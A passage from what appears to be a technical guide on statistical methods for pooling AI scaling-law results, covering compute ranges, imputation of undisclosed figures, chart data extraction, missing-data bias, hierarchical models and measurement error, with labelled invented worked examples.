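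Time horizons also measure ability less precisely at the lower end of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A small gain in ability can therefore move a model's horizon from 4 minutes to 15. They conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A horizon between 2 and 30 minutes is better entered as a wide range than as a precise value.

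### When compute is a range

A range for compute is harder to use than a range for performance. The line predicts performance from compute, so each possible value of compute gives a different prediction, and the fitting program has to average over them. With x for log10 C and y for the outcome, the likelihood is

∫ p(y | x) f(x) dx, taken from l to u

The term p(y | x) is the normal curve around the line's prediction at x, and f(x) is the distribution of compute for models of this kind. The line gives p but not f, so the analyst has to get f from another source. A one-sided statement always requires f, because without it a run "above 10^25" FLOP is as likely to have used 10^28 as 2 × 10^25.

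Other models are one source for f. On Epoch AI's list, the 25 models with a compute figure have a median of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and only two are above 10^26. Entering 10^25 for a typical model on the list would therefore understate its compute by a factor of 2.5.

Kumar and Manning report a more general pattern. In Epoch AI's database of notable models for 2017 to 2023, models ten times larger received 8 to 12.6 times as much of the total training compute. Since each larger model also uses ten times as much, each tenfold band must contain roughly the same number of models, up to the largest run of the year. This supports treating log10 C as uniformly distributed between the reported lower bound and that year's largest run. The largest run in 2023 was about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so "above 10^25" would have a midpoint of 2.2 × 10^25 on the log scale. The database misses many smaller models.

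Evidence about the run itself is better if it exists. In an invented example, an analyst knows roughly how many chips a developer had and for how long. From this, the analyst estimates log10 C with a mean of 25.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the central estimate is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the 90% interval runs from 2.4 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^26. The developer says only that the run was "above 10^25".

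1. Find how far the bound is from the mean in standard deviations. This is (25 − 25.2)/0.5, or −0.4.
2. Work out the probability that the run was above the bound, which is Φ(0.4), or 0.655. The statement rules out the other 34.5%.
3. Divide the height of the standard normal curve at the bound by that probability. This is 0.368/0.655, or 0.562.
4. Add 0.5 × 0.562 to the mean, which becomes 25.48.
5. Multiply the old standard deviation by √(1 − 0.4 × 0.562 − 0.562²). The new one is 0.34.

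The central estimate is now 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the figure from the cluster evidence alone and three times the bound. The updated distribution cuts off sharply at 10^25 FLOP and has a long upper tail, so a fitting program should use the distribution itself if it can, rather than a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation.

The calculation assumes that the developer's silence about higher thresholds is uninformative. If the developer would have said "above 10^26" had it been true, the statement also implies an upper limit of 10^26. The mean is then 25.41 and the standard deviation is 0.26.

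### Three treatments compared

| Treatment | What the analyst assumes about compute within the range | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A distribution f(x) | One estimate with a standard error |
| Multiple imputation | The same distribution, used to draw values | One estimate with a standard error |
| Manski–Tamer bounds | Nothing | A range of possible results |

The likelihood treatment puts the integral above into the fit. It uses all the information at once and is the natural choice for an analyst who is already writing the model.

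Multiple imputation gives nearly the same answer with ordinary fitting software. The analyst fills in each partial report several times with plausible values and fits the model to each completed table.

1. For each partial report, draw a value from the distribution of its compute, given the limits, any other evidence and the model's observed performance.
2. Repeat this to make m completed tables, using a slightly different plausible line each time so that the draws reflect uncertainty about the line.
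3. Fit the same model to each table and record the slope and its squared standard error.
4. Average the m slopes to get the pooled slope.
5. Combine the errors as T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B. W is the average squared standard error and B is the variance of the slopes between tables. The pooled standard error is √T.

The statistician Donald Rubin devised the combining rule. In an invented example, five tables give slopes of 0.50, 0.56, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.44, each with a standard error of 0.06. The pooled slope is 0.50. The within-table variance W is 0.0036 and the between-table variance B is 0.00225, so the total variance T = W + (1 + 1/5)B is 0.0063 and the pooled standard error is 0.079. Analyzing only one table would give 0.06, because that treats the drawn values as real.

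If multiple imputation draws compute values without using performance, the draws will be unrelated to performance within the reported range, and the slope will be too shallow. Using performance to fill in compute and then fitting performance against compute looks circular, and Epoch AI excludes benchmark-based estimates for this reason. A single compute figure derived from scores does enter the fit as if it were independent evidence for the line. In multiple imputation, however, the draws vary from table to table, and models with little other evidence add almost nothing to the precision of the slope.

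Both of these treatments depend on f. Charles Manski and Elie Tamer (2002), in *Inference on Regressions with Interval Data on a Regressor or Outcome*, showed what can be inferred from the data without it. When compute is reported as a range, their method assumes that the true value lies inside the range, that average performance never falls as compute rises, and that the range gives no further information about performance once the true compute is known.

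Average performance at a given level of compute is then at least as high as that of any group of models whose whole range lies at or below that level, and no higher than that of any group whose whole range lies at or above it. Suppose a large invented pool has these averages:

| Reported compute | Average log-odds on an exam |
|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | 0.2 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 0.9 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 1.4 |

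The true average log-odds lies between 0.2 and 0.9 at 10^25 FLOP and between 0.9 and 1.4 at 10^26 FLOP, so ten times the compute adds between 0 and 1.2. A likelihood fit to the same pool might give a slope of 0.6 with a small error, but most of that apparent precision would come from f.

Exact reports narrow the bounds quickly. If some models in the pool used exactly 10^25 FLOP and averaged 0.6, the gain from ten times the compute must be between 0.3 and 0.8. One-sided reports help much less. A group reported as "above 10^25" limits the average for models at or below 10^25, but it doesn't limit the average for larger models, because its members could be any size above the threshold.

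Manski and Tamer's third assumption is doubtful for AI models. All eight models without a figure on Epoch AI's list come from OpenAI or Google. If those developers also get more performance per unit of compute than others, a missing figure is a sign of a better recipe, and the bounds will be wrong. Calculating the bounds separately for each developer and period would help, but few developers have released enough models for that.

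For most pools, the best main analysis is a likelihood fit repeated with two or three choices of f, such as the flat distribution and one based on Epoch AI's list. If the slope changes by more than its standard error between these fits, the choice of f matters more than the noise in the data, and the analyst should report the Manski–Tamer bounds next to the fitted slope.

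## Filling in figures that were never published

A bound such as "more than 10^25 FLOP" at least limits the true figure, but many reports don't give even that. Only 17 of the 51 scaling papers that Li and colleagues surveyed come with scores or saved models. To refit the scaling law from any of the other 34, an analyst has to get the data from the researchers or recover it from their charts.

### Which figures are missing

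The gaps are larger for released models and follow a pattern. Costa compiled a record of 62 systems up to August 2026, of which 35 are open-weight (their parameters are publicly available) and 27 are closed. The table shows how many have a training compute figure and how many have a METR time horizon.

| Available figures | Open-weight systems | Closed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 35 | 1 |
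| Time horizon only | 0 | 19 |
| Both | 0 | 7 |

None of the closed systems released in 2026 has a compute figure. Costa picked systems for a planned analysis of compute and capability, so the counts describe that sample, not AI models in general. The analysis failed because only seven systems had both a compute and a capability figure. With so few, a fitted line cannot show whether compute, better methods or a change in testing produced the trend.

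Developers are also disclosing less. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reported parameter counts stay near 1 trillion for three years. Over that period leading developers stopped publishing the counts, while training compute, which outsiders can estimate, kept rising. Stanford HAI concludes that the reported counts probably understate growth, so a trend fitted to them alone would suggest that models had stopped getting bigger.

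### Reading data from figures

A chart can replace a missing table if the researchers saved it as a vector graphic, which stores the position of every point as coordinates. Hoffmann and colleagues never released the results of their Chinchilla runs as a table, so Besiroglu and colleagues rebuilt them from a chart in the paper's PDF.

1. They converted the page to SVG, a text format that lists each shape with its coordinates and colour.
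2. They used the axis labels to turn each point's position into compute and model size. The size axis had no tick marks, so they assumed that the middle of each label marked its value.
3. They matched each point's colour to a loss, using the chart's colour scale of 256 shades.

The color scale is logarithmic from 2.00 to 5.00, so one shade covers 0.36% of the loss, or 0.007 nats at a loss of 2 and 0.018 at a loss of 5. The chart does not show token counts, but an analyst can calculate them as C/(6N), where C is training compute and N is model size. Reading a model's size 5% too high therefore makes its token count about 5% too low.

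Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs and left out five with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were unusually high. Including the five raises β from 0.366 to 0.452 and B from about 2,100 to 12,500. The allocation exponent, β/(α + β), is 0.51 either way, so it is safer to pool than β or B.

The recovered data showed that the interval Hoffmann's team had reported for the allocation exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was much too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew 240 runs at random from the 240 they had, with repeats allowed, refitted the law, and repeated this 4,000 times. Their 80% interval was about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as the reported one. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the reported width would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs. That is about 600,000 runs, and Hoffmann's team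 had trained only a little over 400.

The fitting program stopped too early during the bootstrap, as it had in the main fit. Each refit barely moved from its starting point, so the results looked almost identical. When Li and colleagues refitted the recovered runs starting from Hoffmann's published constants, they got nearly the same law back, but a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit.

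Rounding can also distort a published scaling law. The Chinchilla paper gives β as 0.28, but comments in the source file for its text give 0.2849. At 10^11 tokens, the rounded value makes the data term 13% larger, which adds about 0.04 nats to the predicted loss. When a paper gives constants to only two digits, its source file is worth checking for more precise values.

Software can now do the whole extraction. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, describe a program that finds the axes, reads their labels and decodes every point. A value v sits at position u = av + b on the page, where a is the scale of the axis and b its offset. The error in a recovered value is at most about

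Δ/(2|a|) + ε(|v| + |b/a|)

Here Δ is the smallest step in the stored coordinates and ε is the relative error in the estimates of a and b. The first term is usually negligible. The second is the calibration error, which comes from estimating a and b from the tick marks and their rounded labels. It limits the result to three or four significant figures. In tests on charts whose underlying data were public, the median error was about 0.09%.

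On a logarithmic axis, the calibration error applies to the logarithm of the value. If the axis covers five orders of magnitude, an error of one part in a thousand of its length is 0.005 orders of magnitude, or about 1.2% of the value. Converting the PDF to SVG first, as Besiroglu and colleagues did, loses some precision, but the error this adds is far smaller than the calibration error.

Sun and Xiao tested their program on a different Chinchilla chart, which shows loss on an axis instead of by colour. From 115 points they got an allocation exponent of about 0.50 with an interval 0.045 wide. This result rules out misread colours as the reason for Besiroglu's wide interval. Both teams used the same training runs, so it is not a second experiment.

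The method works only on vector graphics. For a chart saved as an image, tracing by hand gives perhaps two or three significant figures. Sun and Xiao's program checks its output by redrawing the chart and comparing it with the original, but the comparison leaves out text, so a misread axis label could go unnoticed. Comparing one recovered point with a number printed in the paper would catch that error.

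### Estimating compute from chips, time and spending

When a developer has published nothing about a model's training, not even a chart, the analyst can still estimate compute by multiplying chips by time, as in the hardware formula. The inputs then have to be ranges. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute this way, using second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

In an invented example, press reports suggest that a developer used 8,000 to 16,000 H100s for 60 to 120 days, and the analyst assumes 30–50% utilisation. The logarithmic midpoints give 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives a range of 1.2 to 8.2 × 10^25, but the three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each range is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the standard deviations are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.07 orders of magnitude. These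 combine to √(0.09² + 0.09² + 0.07²), or about 0.15, so the 90% interval is 1.8 to 5.5 × 10^25. If the chip count and duration come from the same leak, they could be wrong in the same direction, and the wider range is safer.

Spending is less direct evidence. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided the known training cost by a cloud provider's price for chips. Company accounts cover much more than one model. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026, they disclosed what they had spent on compute for research and development. Epoch AI compared that spending with the final training runs of models released about a quarter later, so it matched MiniMax's spending from the last quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 with the company's 2025 models.

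Research spending also pays for experiments and abandoned runs, so it gives an upper limit for the final runs, not an estimate of any one of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a similar limit for five leading developers by estimating the compute each uses for research, training and serving models. These upper limits are most useful when a report gives only a lower limit.

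### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

If there is little evidence about hardware or spending, the model's scores offer a rough guide. Epoch AI's procedure has five steps.

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, both for models with known compute and for the model in question.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using the models with known compute. Epoch AI keeps only those at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, since the models it wants to estimate are probably efficient too.
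3. Find the compute at which each curve reaches the new model's score.
4. Take the median of these estimates.
5. Test the method by hiding the compute of known models and estimating it, then combine the result with any other evidence about the developer's resources.

The invented example below uses a logistic curve for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Compute for a score of 50% | Gain in log-odds from ten times the compute | New model's score | Implied compute |
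|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.8 | 60% | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Y | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.0 | 70% | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Z | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.5 | 55% | 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

The median is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Benchmark Z has the flattest curve, so a five-point difference in its score changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5.

In Epoch AI's tests, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train but was estimated at 4.6 × 10^24. The method counts any extra efficiency as extra compute, so a curve through Grok 4, for example, would overestimate the compute of the more efficient GPT-5 about 11-fold. Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, which use extra compute when answering, or to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the reference models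 and probably used better methods.

These estimates add false precision to a fit of scores against compute. Suppose an analyst fits the line y = p + qx to models with known compute, where x is log10 C and y is the score in log-odds. For a model with no compute figure, the method gives x = (y − p)/q, which puts the model exactly on the line. Adding that point leaves the slope unchanged, but the fit now includes an extra observation with zero residual. If 10 models have known compute and the analyst adds 20 estimated ones with the same average and spread, the standard error of the slope falls to 31% of its original value, even though the added points contain no new information about the slope.

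The problem remains if the outcome is a time horizon, because a model with an unusually good training recipe tends to have both high benchmark scores and a long horizon. Compute estimates based on benchmark scores are still useful for other purposes, such as counting models above 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI's database has a field for the estimation method, which analysts can use to filter out compute values estimated from benchmark scores. The filter may miss values that depend only partly or indirectly on those scores. The figures for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2 combine benchmark scores with hardware evidence, and Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 starts from the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had estimated from scores. An analyst therefore has to read each model's notes and trace the estimate back to its source.

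### When dropping closed models biases a slope

Excluding every model without a usable figure avoids circular estimates but can bias the results. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 10^24 FLOP, ten times the compute added about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond. The trend leaves out many of the strongest models, including o1, because they lack compute estimates. Whether this biases the slope depends on why the estimates are missing.

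Statisticians distinguish three cases, which Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, define for medical research. In terms of AI models, they are:

- **Missing completely at random.** The gaps have nothing to do with the models, as when a database editor overlooks a few reports.
- **Missing at random.** Recorded facts explain the gaps. For example, closed developers may publish less, but among closed models with the same release date and score, those with and without figures used similar compute.
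- **Missing not at random.** The gaps depend on the missing values even after accounting for everything on record. For example, a developer may withhold a figure because the run was unusually large.

The recorded data cannot show whether a gap belongs to the second case or the third, since that depends on the values nobody has.

For a straight-line fit, dropping incomplete rows leaves the slope unbiased if, among models with the same compute, the chance of having a published figure does not depend on the score. This is true even if developers withhold compute because of its size, as Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) point out in *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR*. In an invented example, two developers each train models with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The first developer's models have log-odds of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 on an exam, and the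 second's are 0.6 higher at every size.

| Models with no compute figure | Models left | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.80 |
| Both models at 10^26 FLOP | 4 | 0.80 |
| All of the better developer's models | 3 | 0.80 |
| The better developer's two largest models | 4 | 0.64 |
| Every model with log-odds above 1.3 | 3 | 0.50 |

If the better developer publishes nothing, the slope is right but the line is 0.3 too low. If that developer publishes compute only for its small model, its better recipe raises only the lower end of the line, so the slope is too shallow. This is the most likely problem in real pools, because leading developers have become more secretive as their models have grown. The slope can also be too steep. A developer that trains a large model with little compute has a good reason to publish the figure, and if many do, the published large runs will be unusually efficient.

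Adding release date and access type to the fit helps only where some closed models have compute figures. Costa's record has none for 2026.

Standard multiple imputation assumes that data are missing at random, so it can correct the case in the last row of the table, where the gaps depend on scores that the analyst can see. It can introduce bias when developers withhold compute because of its size, although dropping the rows works then. If the gaps depend on both the scores and the compute, neither method is reliable.

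A table completed by imputation also contains less information than it appears to. Hughes and colleagues explain that when only the predictor or only the outcome is missing, the incomplete rows add little or no information about the slope unless other variables help to fill them. In Costa's record, 36 systems lack a time horizon and 19 lack compute. Filling both columns from the pattern in the seven complete rows would produce 62 full rows, with hardly any more information about the slope than the original seven. Evidence about chips or spending would make the imputed compute values more useful.

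### Shifting the imputed values

Nobody can check why a figure is missing, so the analyst should test how much the result depends on the assumed reason. The standard technique is delta adjustment, which *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* applies to a health survey. The analyst imputes the missing values as usual, adds a fixed amount δ to each, refits the model, and repeats this for a range of δ. For compute, δ is in orders of magnitude, so a δ of 0.3 roughly doubles every imputed value.

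In an invented example, four open models took 10^24, 10^24.5, 10^25 and 10^25.5 FLOP to train and have log-odds of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. Three closed models have log-odds of 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2, and rough evidence about chips suggests they took 10^25.5, 10^26 and 10^26.5 FLOP to train. Each closed model has one imputed value instead of several to keep the arithmetic short.

| True compute of closed models, relative to the estimate | δ | Slope of one line through all seven |
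|---|---|---|
| A quarter | −0.6 | 1.11 |
| Half | −0.3 | 1.02 |
| The same | 0 | 0.90 |
| Double | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| Four times | 0.6 | 0.68 |

The open models alone have a slope of 0.80. The claim that adding the closed models makes the slope steeper fails once δ reaches 0.25, or 1.8 times the estimated compute. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* calls such a value the tipping point and recommends judging it against a difference that would matter in practice. Here the natural comparison is the likely error in the compute estimates. Guesses about chips can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.8, so the claim is weak.

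The shift should depend on the regression being fitted. If closed developers have their own intercept, shifting all their models by the same amount leaves the slope at 0.80 whatever δ is, so the test can't show whether errors in the estimates affect the slope. A shift that grows with model size is more informative. If the estimate is right for the smallest closed model but too low by a factor of 1.4 for the middle one and 2 for the largest, the slope falls to 0.73.

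*A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression* (Gorbach, Morris and Carpenter, 2026) tested eight methods on simulated data in which both the predictor and the outcome had gaps that were not random. Every method was biased in at least one scenario. A version of imputation with shifts gave intervals of about the right width in most scenarios, but only if the shifts were close to the true ones. The analyst should therefore report the slope over the whole range of plausible shifts instead of choosing one.

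The same test works for missing outcomes. *Change of d-irection*, a 2026 paper on combining psychology studies, treats results reported on a different scale as missing values on the common one, then imputes and shifts them. An analyst pooling AI results could do this for open models that METR never tested, by imputing time horizons from their benchmark scores. If those models are weaker on long tasks than their scores suggest, the imputed horizons will be too long, so the analyst would try downward shifts first.

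## Fitting one model to results from many sources

After the conversions, the analyst has a table in common units, with ranges or several imputed values where exact figures are missing. The rows still come from teams that used different training recipes and tests. If a pooled fit doesn't account for a difference between sources, that difference can bias the estimated slope.

*A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) describes three ways statisticians model grouped data. Complete pooling uses one set of parameters for all groups. No pooling estimates each group separately. Partial pooling gives each group its own parameters but assumes they come from a shared distribution. For scaling results, complete pooling means fitting one line through all the points, and partial pooling means fitting a hierarchical model. Averaging published exponents combines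 the results of separate fits.

### One line through all the points

In this invented example, two teams each trained three models and tested them on the same exam.

| Ladder | Training compute (log10 FLOP) | Log-odds on the exam | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22, 23, 24 | 0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 24, 25, 26 | 1.8, 2.3, 2.8 | 0.50 |

Both ladders have a slope of 0.50, but a single line through all six points has a slope of 0.74. Team B's better recipe adds 0.8 at every size, and team B also trained larger models, so the single line's slope includes the gain from the recipe as well as the effect of compute. The line explains 93% of the variation, so a good fit does not rule out this error. If team B had instead scored 0.8 lower at every size, perhaps because of a stricter evaluation program, the single line's slope would be 0.26. Fitting a separate intercept for each ladder gives a slope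 of 0.50 in both cases.

### Averaging published exponents

Averaging avoids this mistake because each exponent comes from a single source. The analyst still has to choose the weights. Suppose four invented ladders have these slopes:

| Ladder | Published slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Q | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| S | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The plain average of the four slopes is 0.61, because the very uncertain ladder S counts as much as the others. Weighting each slope by one over its squared standard error gives 0.49, with a standard error of 0.02. That error is too small, because the calculation assumes that all four ladders have the same true slope. The DerSimonian–Laird method, which is common in medical research, also estimates how much the true slopes vary. Here it estimates their standard deviation at 0.055. Adding the square of that to each squared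 standard error before weighting leaves the average at 0.49 but doubles its standard error to 0.04.

Averaging exponents leaves out any source that published results for only one model, because a slope can't be estimated from one point. The average also doesn't give the level of the line, which a forecast needs.

### The hierarchical model

A hierarchical model fits all the rows at once. For row i from source j, with x as the log10 of training compute,

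y_ij = a + u_j + (b + v_j)(x_ij − x₀) + e_ij

The source terms u_j and v_j come from normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations σ and τ. The remaining error e_ij has standard deviation s.

| Term | What it is | What it absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| a | Average outcome at the reference compute x₀ | The overall level of performance |
| b | Average slope | The shared return to compute |
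| u_j | How far source j lies above or below the average line | A recipe that is better at every size, an easier test, a constant factor in the compute figures |
| v_j | How much steeper or shallower source j is | Counting errors that grow with model size, a badly chosen warm-up, token budgets that hold back the strongest models |
| e_ij | What is left for each model | Random variation between training runs, choices specific to one model, noise in the test |

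The reference compute x₀ should be near the middle of the data, such as 24. Without x₀, a would describe a model trained with one FLOP, and an error of 0.05 in the slope would move a by 1.2. If a report gives the outcome as a range, the same interval formula applies, but the prediction comes from this line.

*Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows why the slope has to vary between sources as well as the intercept. Adding film genres to the prompts of a model that recommends films lowered its accuracy at small scale but raised it at full scale. Changing only the intercept cannot represent this result, because it shifts accuracy in the same direction at every scale.

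Partial pooling pulls each source's slope towards the average, and pulls harder when the slope is estimated less precisely. The weight on a source's own slope is τ²/(τ² + its squared standard error). With the four ladders above, P moves from 0.42 to 0.45, Q moves from 0.55 to 0.52, and R hardly changes. S drops from 0.95 to 0.51 because its own slope gets only 3% of the weight.

Four or five sources are too few to estimate τ well, so the prior matters. *Evolving spatiotemporal patterns and urban scaling of deaths from external causes* (2026) fits a similar model, with an overall exponent and one for each state, but its priors are so wide that the data determine the estimates. A small pool of AI results needs a tighter prior, and *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026) offers a starting point. In that study, 127 graduate students independently ran the same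 protocol on assigned datasets, with the same random seed. Their exponents for the same dataset and type of model still varied by about 14%, or 0.07 for an exponent of 0.5, because the protocol didn't specify details such as how to handle missing values. The models were decision trees and simple regressions, so this figure is only a rough guide for language models.

For loss, the analyst can apply the same idea to Hoffmann's formula by giving each source its own E, A and B and partially pooling α and β. In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions by how well they predicted results left out of the fit, and chose one with a similar structure. It has separate values of A and B for each benchmark and shared exponents. It has no floor, because their data were not enough to estimate one. When they replaced N and D with compute alone, they got an implausibly short doubling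 time for training efficiency of one to five months, compared with about eight months in their main model.

### Errors in the compute figures

A standard fit treats x as exact, but many compute figures are far from exact. The effect on the slope depends on how the error arose.

In classical error, the recorded value is the true value plus independent noise. The noise spreads the points out horizontally, which flattens the line. The fitted slope is the true slope times

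var(x) / (var(x) + var(error))

Suppose the true values of x have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the error in x has a standard deviation of 0.6, about what Epoch AI's "likely" grade implies. The attenuation factor is then 0.64/(0.64 + 0.36) = 0.64, so a true slope of 0.50 appears as 0.32.

In Berkson error, the true value is the recorded value plus independent noise. This happens when the analyst records a group's average for every model in the group. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a radon study that used group averages for people whose own exposure was missing. If the averages are exact and the true values vary equally within each group, the slope of a straight-line fit is unbiased.

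The next table shows both kinds of error in an invented example. The true slope is 0.50, and every error is half an order of magnitude up or down.

| Kind of error | True compute (log10 FLOP) | Recorded compute (log10 FLOP) | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Two models each at 24, 25 and 26 | 23.5 and 24.5, 24.5 and 25.5, 25.5 and 26.5 | 0.36 |
| Berkson | 23.5 and 24.5, 24.5 and 25.5, 25.5 and 26.5 | Two models each at 24, 25 and 26 | 0.50 |

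Berkson error adds vertical scatter. If the slope is 0.5 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.6, the added scatter has a standard deviation of 0.3.

Most compute estimates contain some of each kind, but usually one dominates.

| Compute figure | Main kind of error |
|---|---|
| Leaked chip count or training time | Classical |
| Value traced by hand from a chart | Classical, usually small |
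| Reported chip-hours with a typical utilisation filled in | Berkson |
| Average for similar models, filled in for a missing figure | Berkson |
| Rounded figure | Close to Berkson |
| Estimate from benchmark scores | Neither, because the error depends on performance |

Filling in a typical utilisation causes Berkson error because the true utilisation varies around the assumed one. Filling in a random draw around a group average instead adds noise to the recorded value, which flattens the slope if the imputation ignores performance.

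Source intercepts make classical error more damaging because they leave only the differences within each source to estimate the slope, and these are smaller than the differences across the pooled data. If the true values within a source have a standard deviation of 0.4, classical error with a standard deviation of 0.6 cuts a slope of 0.50 to 0.15. But if the error is the same for every model from a source, as when one wrong chip type affects a whole family, the intercept absorbs it and the slope is unaffected.

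Adding release date to the fit can make errors in compute look like gains in efficiency. Suppose, in a hypothetical pool, that compute has the same spread and error as before, grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and has a correlation of 0.8 with release date. Only 36% of the variance in compute, or 0.23, is then independent of the date. The error variance is 0.36, so the slope is multiplied by 0.23/(0.23 + 0.36), or 0.39, and falls from 0.50 to 0.20. The date coefficient absorbs the lost part of the slope times the yearly growth in compute, which is 0.21 a year. Even if training methods had not improved, the fit would show efficiency growing about 12-fold a year.

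Measurement errors can also make a slope too steep. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* warns that the bias can go in any direction when a fit has several badly measured inputs.

### Correcting for errors in compute

If the size of a classical error is known, the analyst can correct for it in several ways.

- **Regression calibration** replaces each recorded value with the expected true value. With a factor of 0.64 and an average of 25, a recorded 26 becomes 25.64. The points move closer together and the slope returns from 0.32 to 0.50.
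- **Simulation-extrapolation** adds more noise on purpose, much as Schaeffer and colleagues damaged parameter counts. In the example, doubling the error variance lowers the slope to 0.24 and tripling it lowers the slope to 0.19. The analyst fits a curve to 0.32, 0.24 and 0.19 and extends it back to zero error.
- **A measurement model** adds the unknown true values to the hierarchical fit. For a classical row, the recorded value is a noisy reading of the true one. For a Berkson row, the true value is a draw centred on the recorded one.

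A measurement model is the best choice for most pools because each row can have its own kind and size of error. The other two methods suit a quick check.

Dividing a slope by a correction factor of 0.64 also makes it less certain, raising a standard error of 0.04 to 0.06. The factor has to come from outside the main data, for example from models with two independent estimates. Erben and colleagues compared 23 such models and found an average gap of 0.15 orders of magnitude. A classical error of that size flattens a slope by only 3% if the true spread is 0.8, so well-documented models need little correction.

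### Exponents from different fitting methods

Two published exponents can differ because the researchers fitted their data differently. Hoffmann and colleagues introduced two widely used ways to estimate a, the exponent in N ∝ C^a. One of them, the parabola method, has three steps.

1. Train models of several sizes at each of several compute budgets.
2. At each budget, fit a parabola to loss against log N and take its lowest point as the best size.
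3. Fit a line to the log of the best size against log C. Its slope is a.

The full-formula method fits all five constants of the loss formula to all the runs at once and calculates a as β/(α + β).

In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that the parabola method gives biased answers even on noise-free data. They generated losses from known formulas and tried to recover the constants. A parabola is symmetric, but the true curve is symmetric only if α equals β. When α and β differ, the lowest point of the parabola is off by the same factor at every budget, so the exponent a is right but the recommended sizes are wrong. With Chinchilla-like exponents and model sizes from a sixteenth to 16 times the best one, the estimated best token count at 10^24 FLOP was off by about 5%. With α three times β, it was off by 23%.

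Researchers have to guess the best model size before they train anything. If their guesses get worse as budgets grow, the range of sizes they test drifts away from the best size, which biases the estimated exponent a. Published charts from the Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek studies show signs of this drift.

Czech and colleagues also recovered data on the Llama 3 runs from a chart. At the compute of the 405-billion-parameter model, the parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than the full formula did, which would waste 6.5% of the compute. When the team removed runs far from the best model size, along with compute budgets whose curves were nearly flat, the two methods almost agreed.

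Fits of the full formula can disagree too, as the results for the Chinchilla runs show.

| Fit to the Chinchilla runs | α | β | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original constants | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.46 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refit | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.51 |
| Czech and colleagues, squared error in loss | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.57 |
| Czech and colleagues, squared error in log loss | 0.352 | 0.443 | 0.56 |

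When compute increases a thousandfold, exponents of 0.46 and 0.57 lead to optimal model sizes that differ by about a factor of two. A known mistake in the original fit accounts for part of the range in exponents. The teams also kept different runs, and β is sensitive to that choice. Czech and colleagues used 217 runs, each with less than 10^21 FLOP.

Very different constants may also fit the data about equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for constants that matched four published ladders at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, the most and least optimistic of these fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss. Some of that gap arises because the standard procedure misses the best fit. But on an invented ladder, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still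 differed by a factor of 75.

When the individual runs are available, the analyst should refit every ladder with the same formula and the same measure of error. Czech and colleagues suggest a stable way to do this. For any fixed α and β, ordinary least squares gives the best E, A and B exactly, so the program only has to search over α and β. If a source gives only an exponent, the analyst should record the fitting method in the table and assign a wider error than the published one.

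### Borrowing parameters between model families

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2025), Choshen, Zhang and Andreas tested how well scaling laws carry over between model families. They collected losses for 485 published models in more than 40 families and estimated over 1,000 scaling laws. In the main test, they fitted a law to a family's smaller models and used it to predict the loss of the largest.

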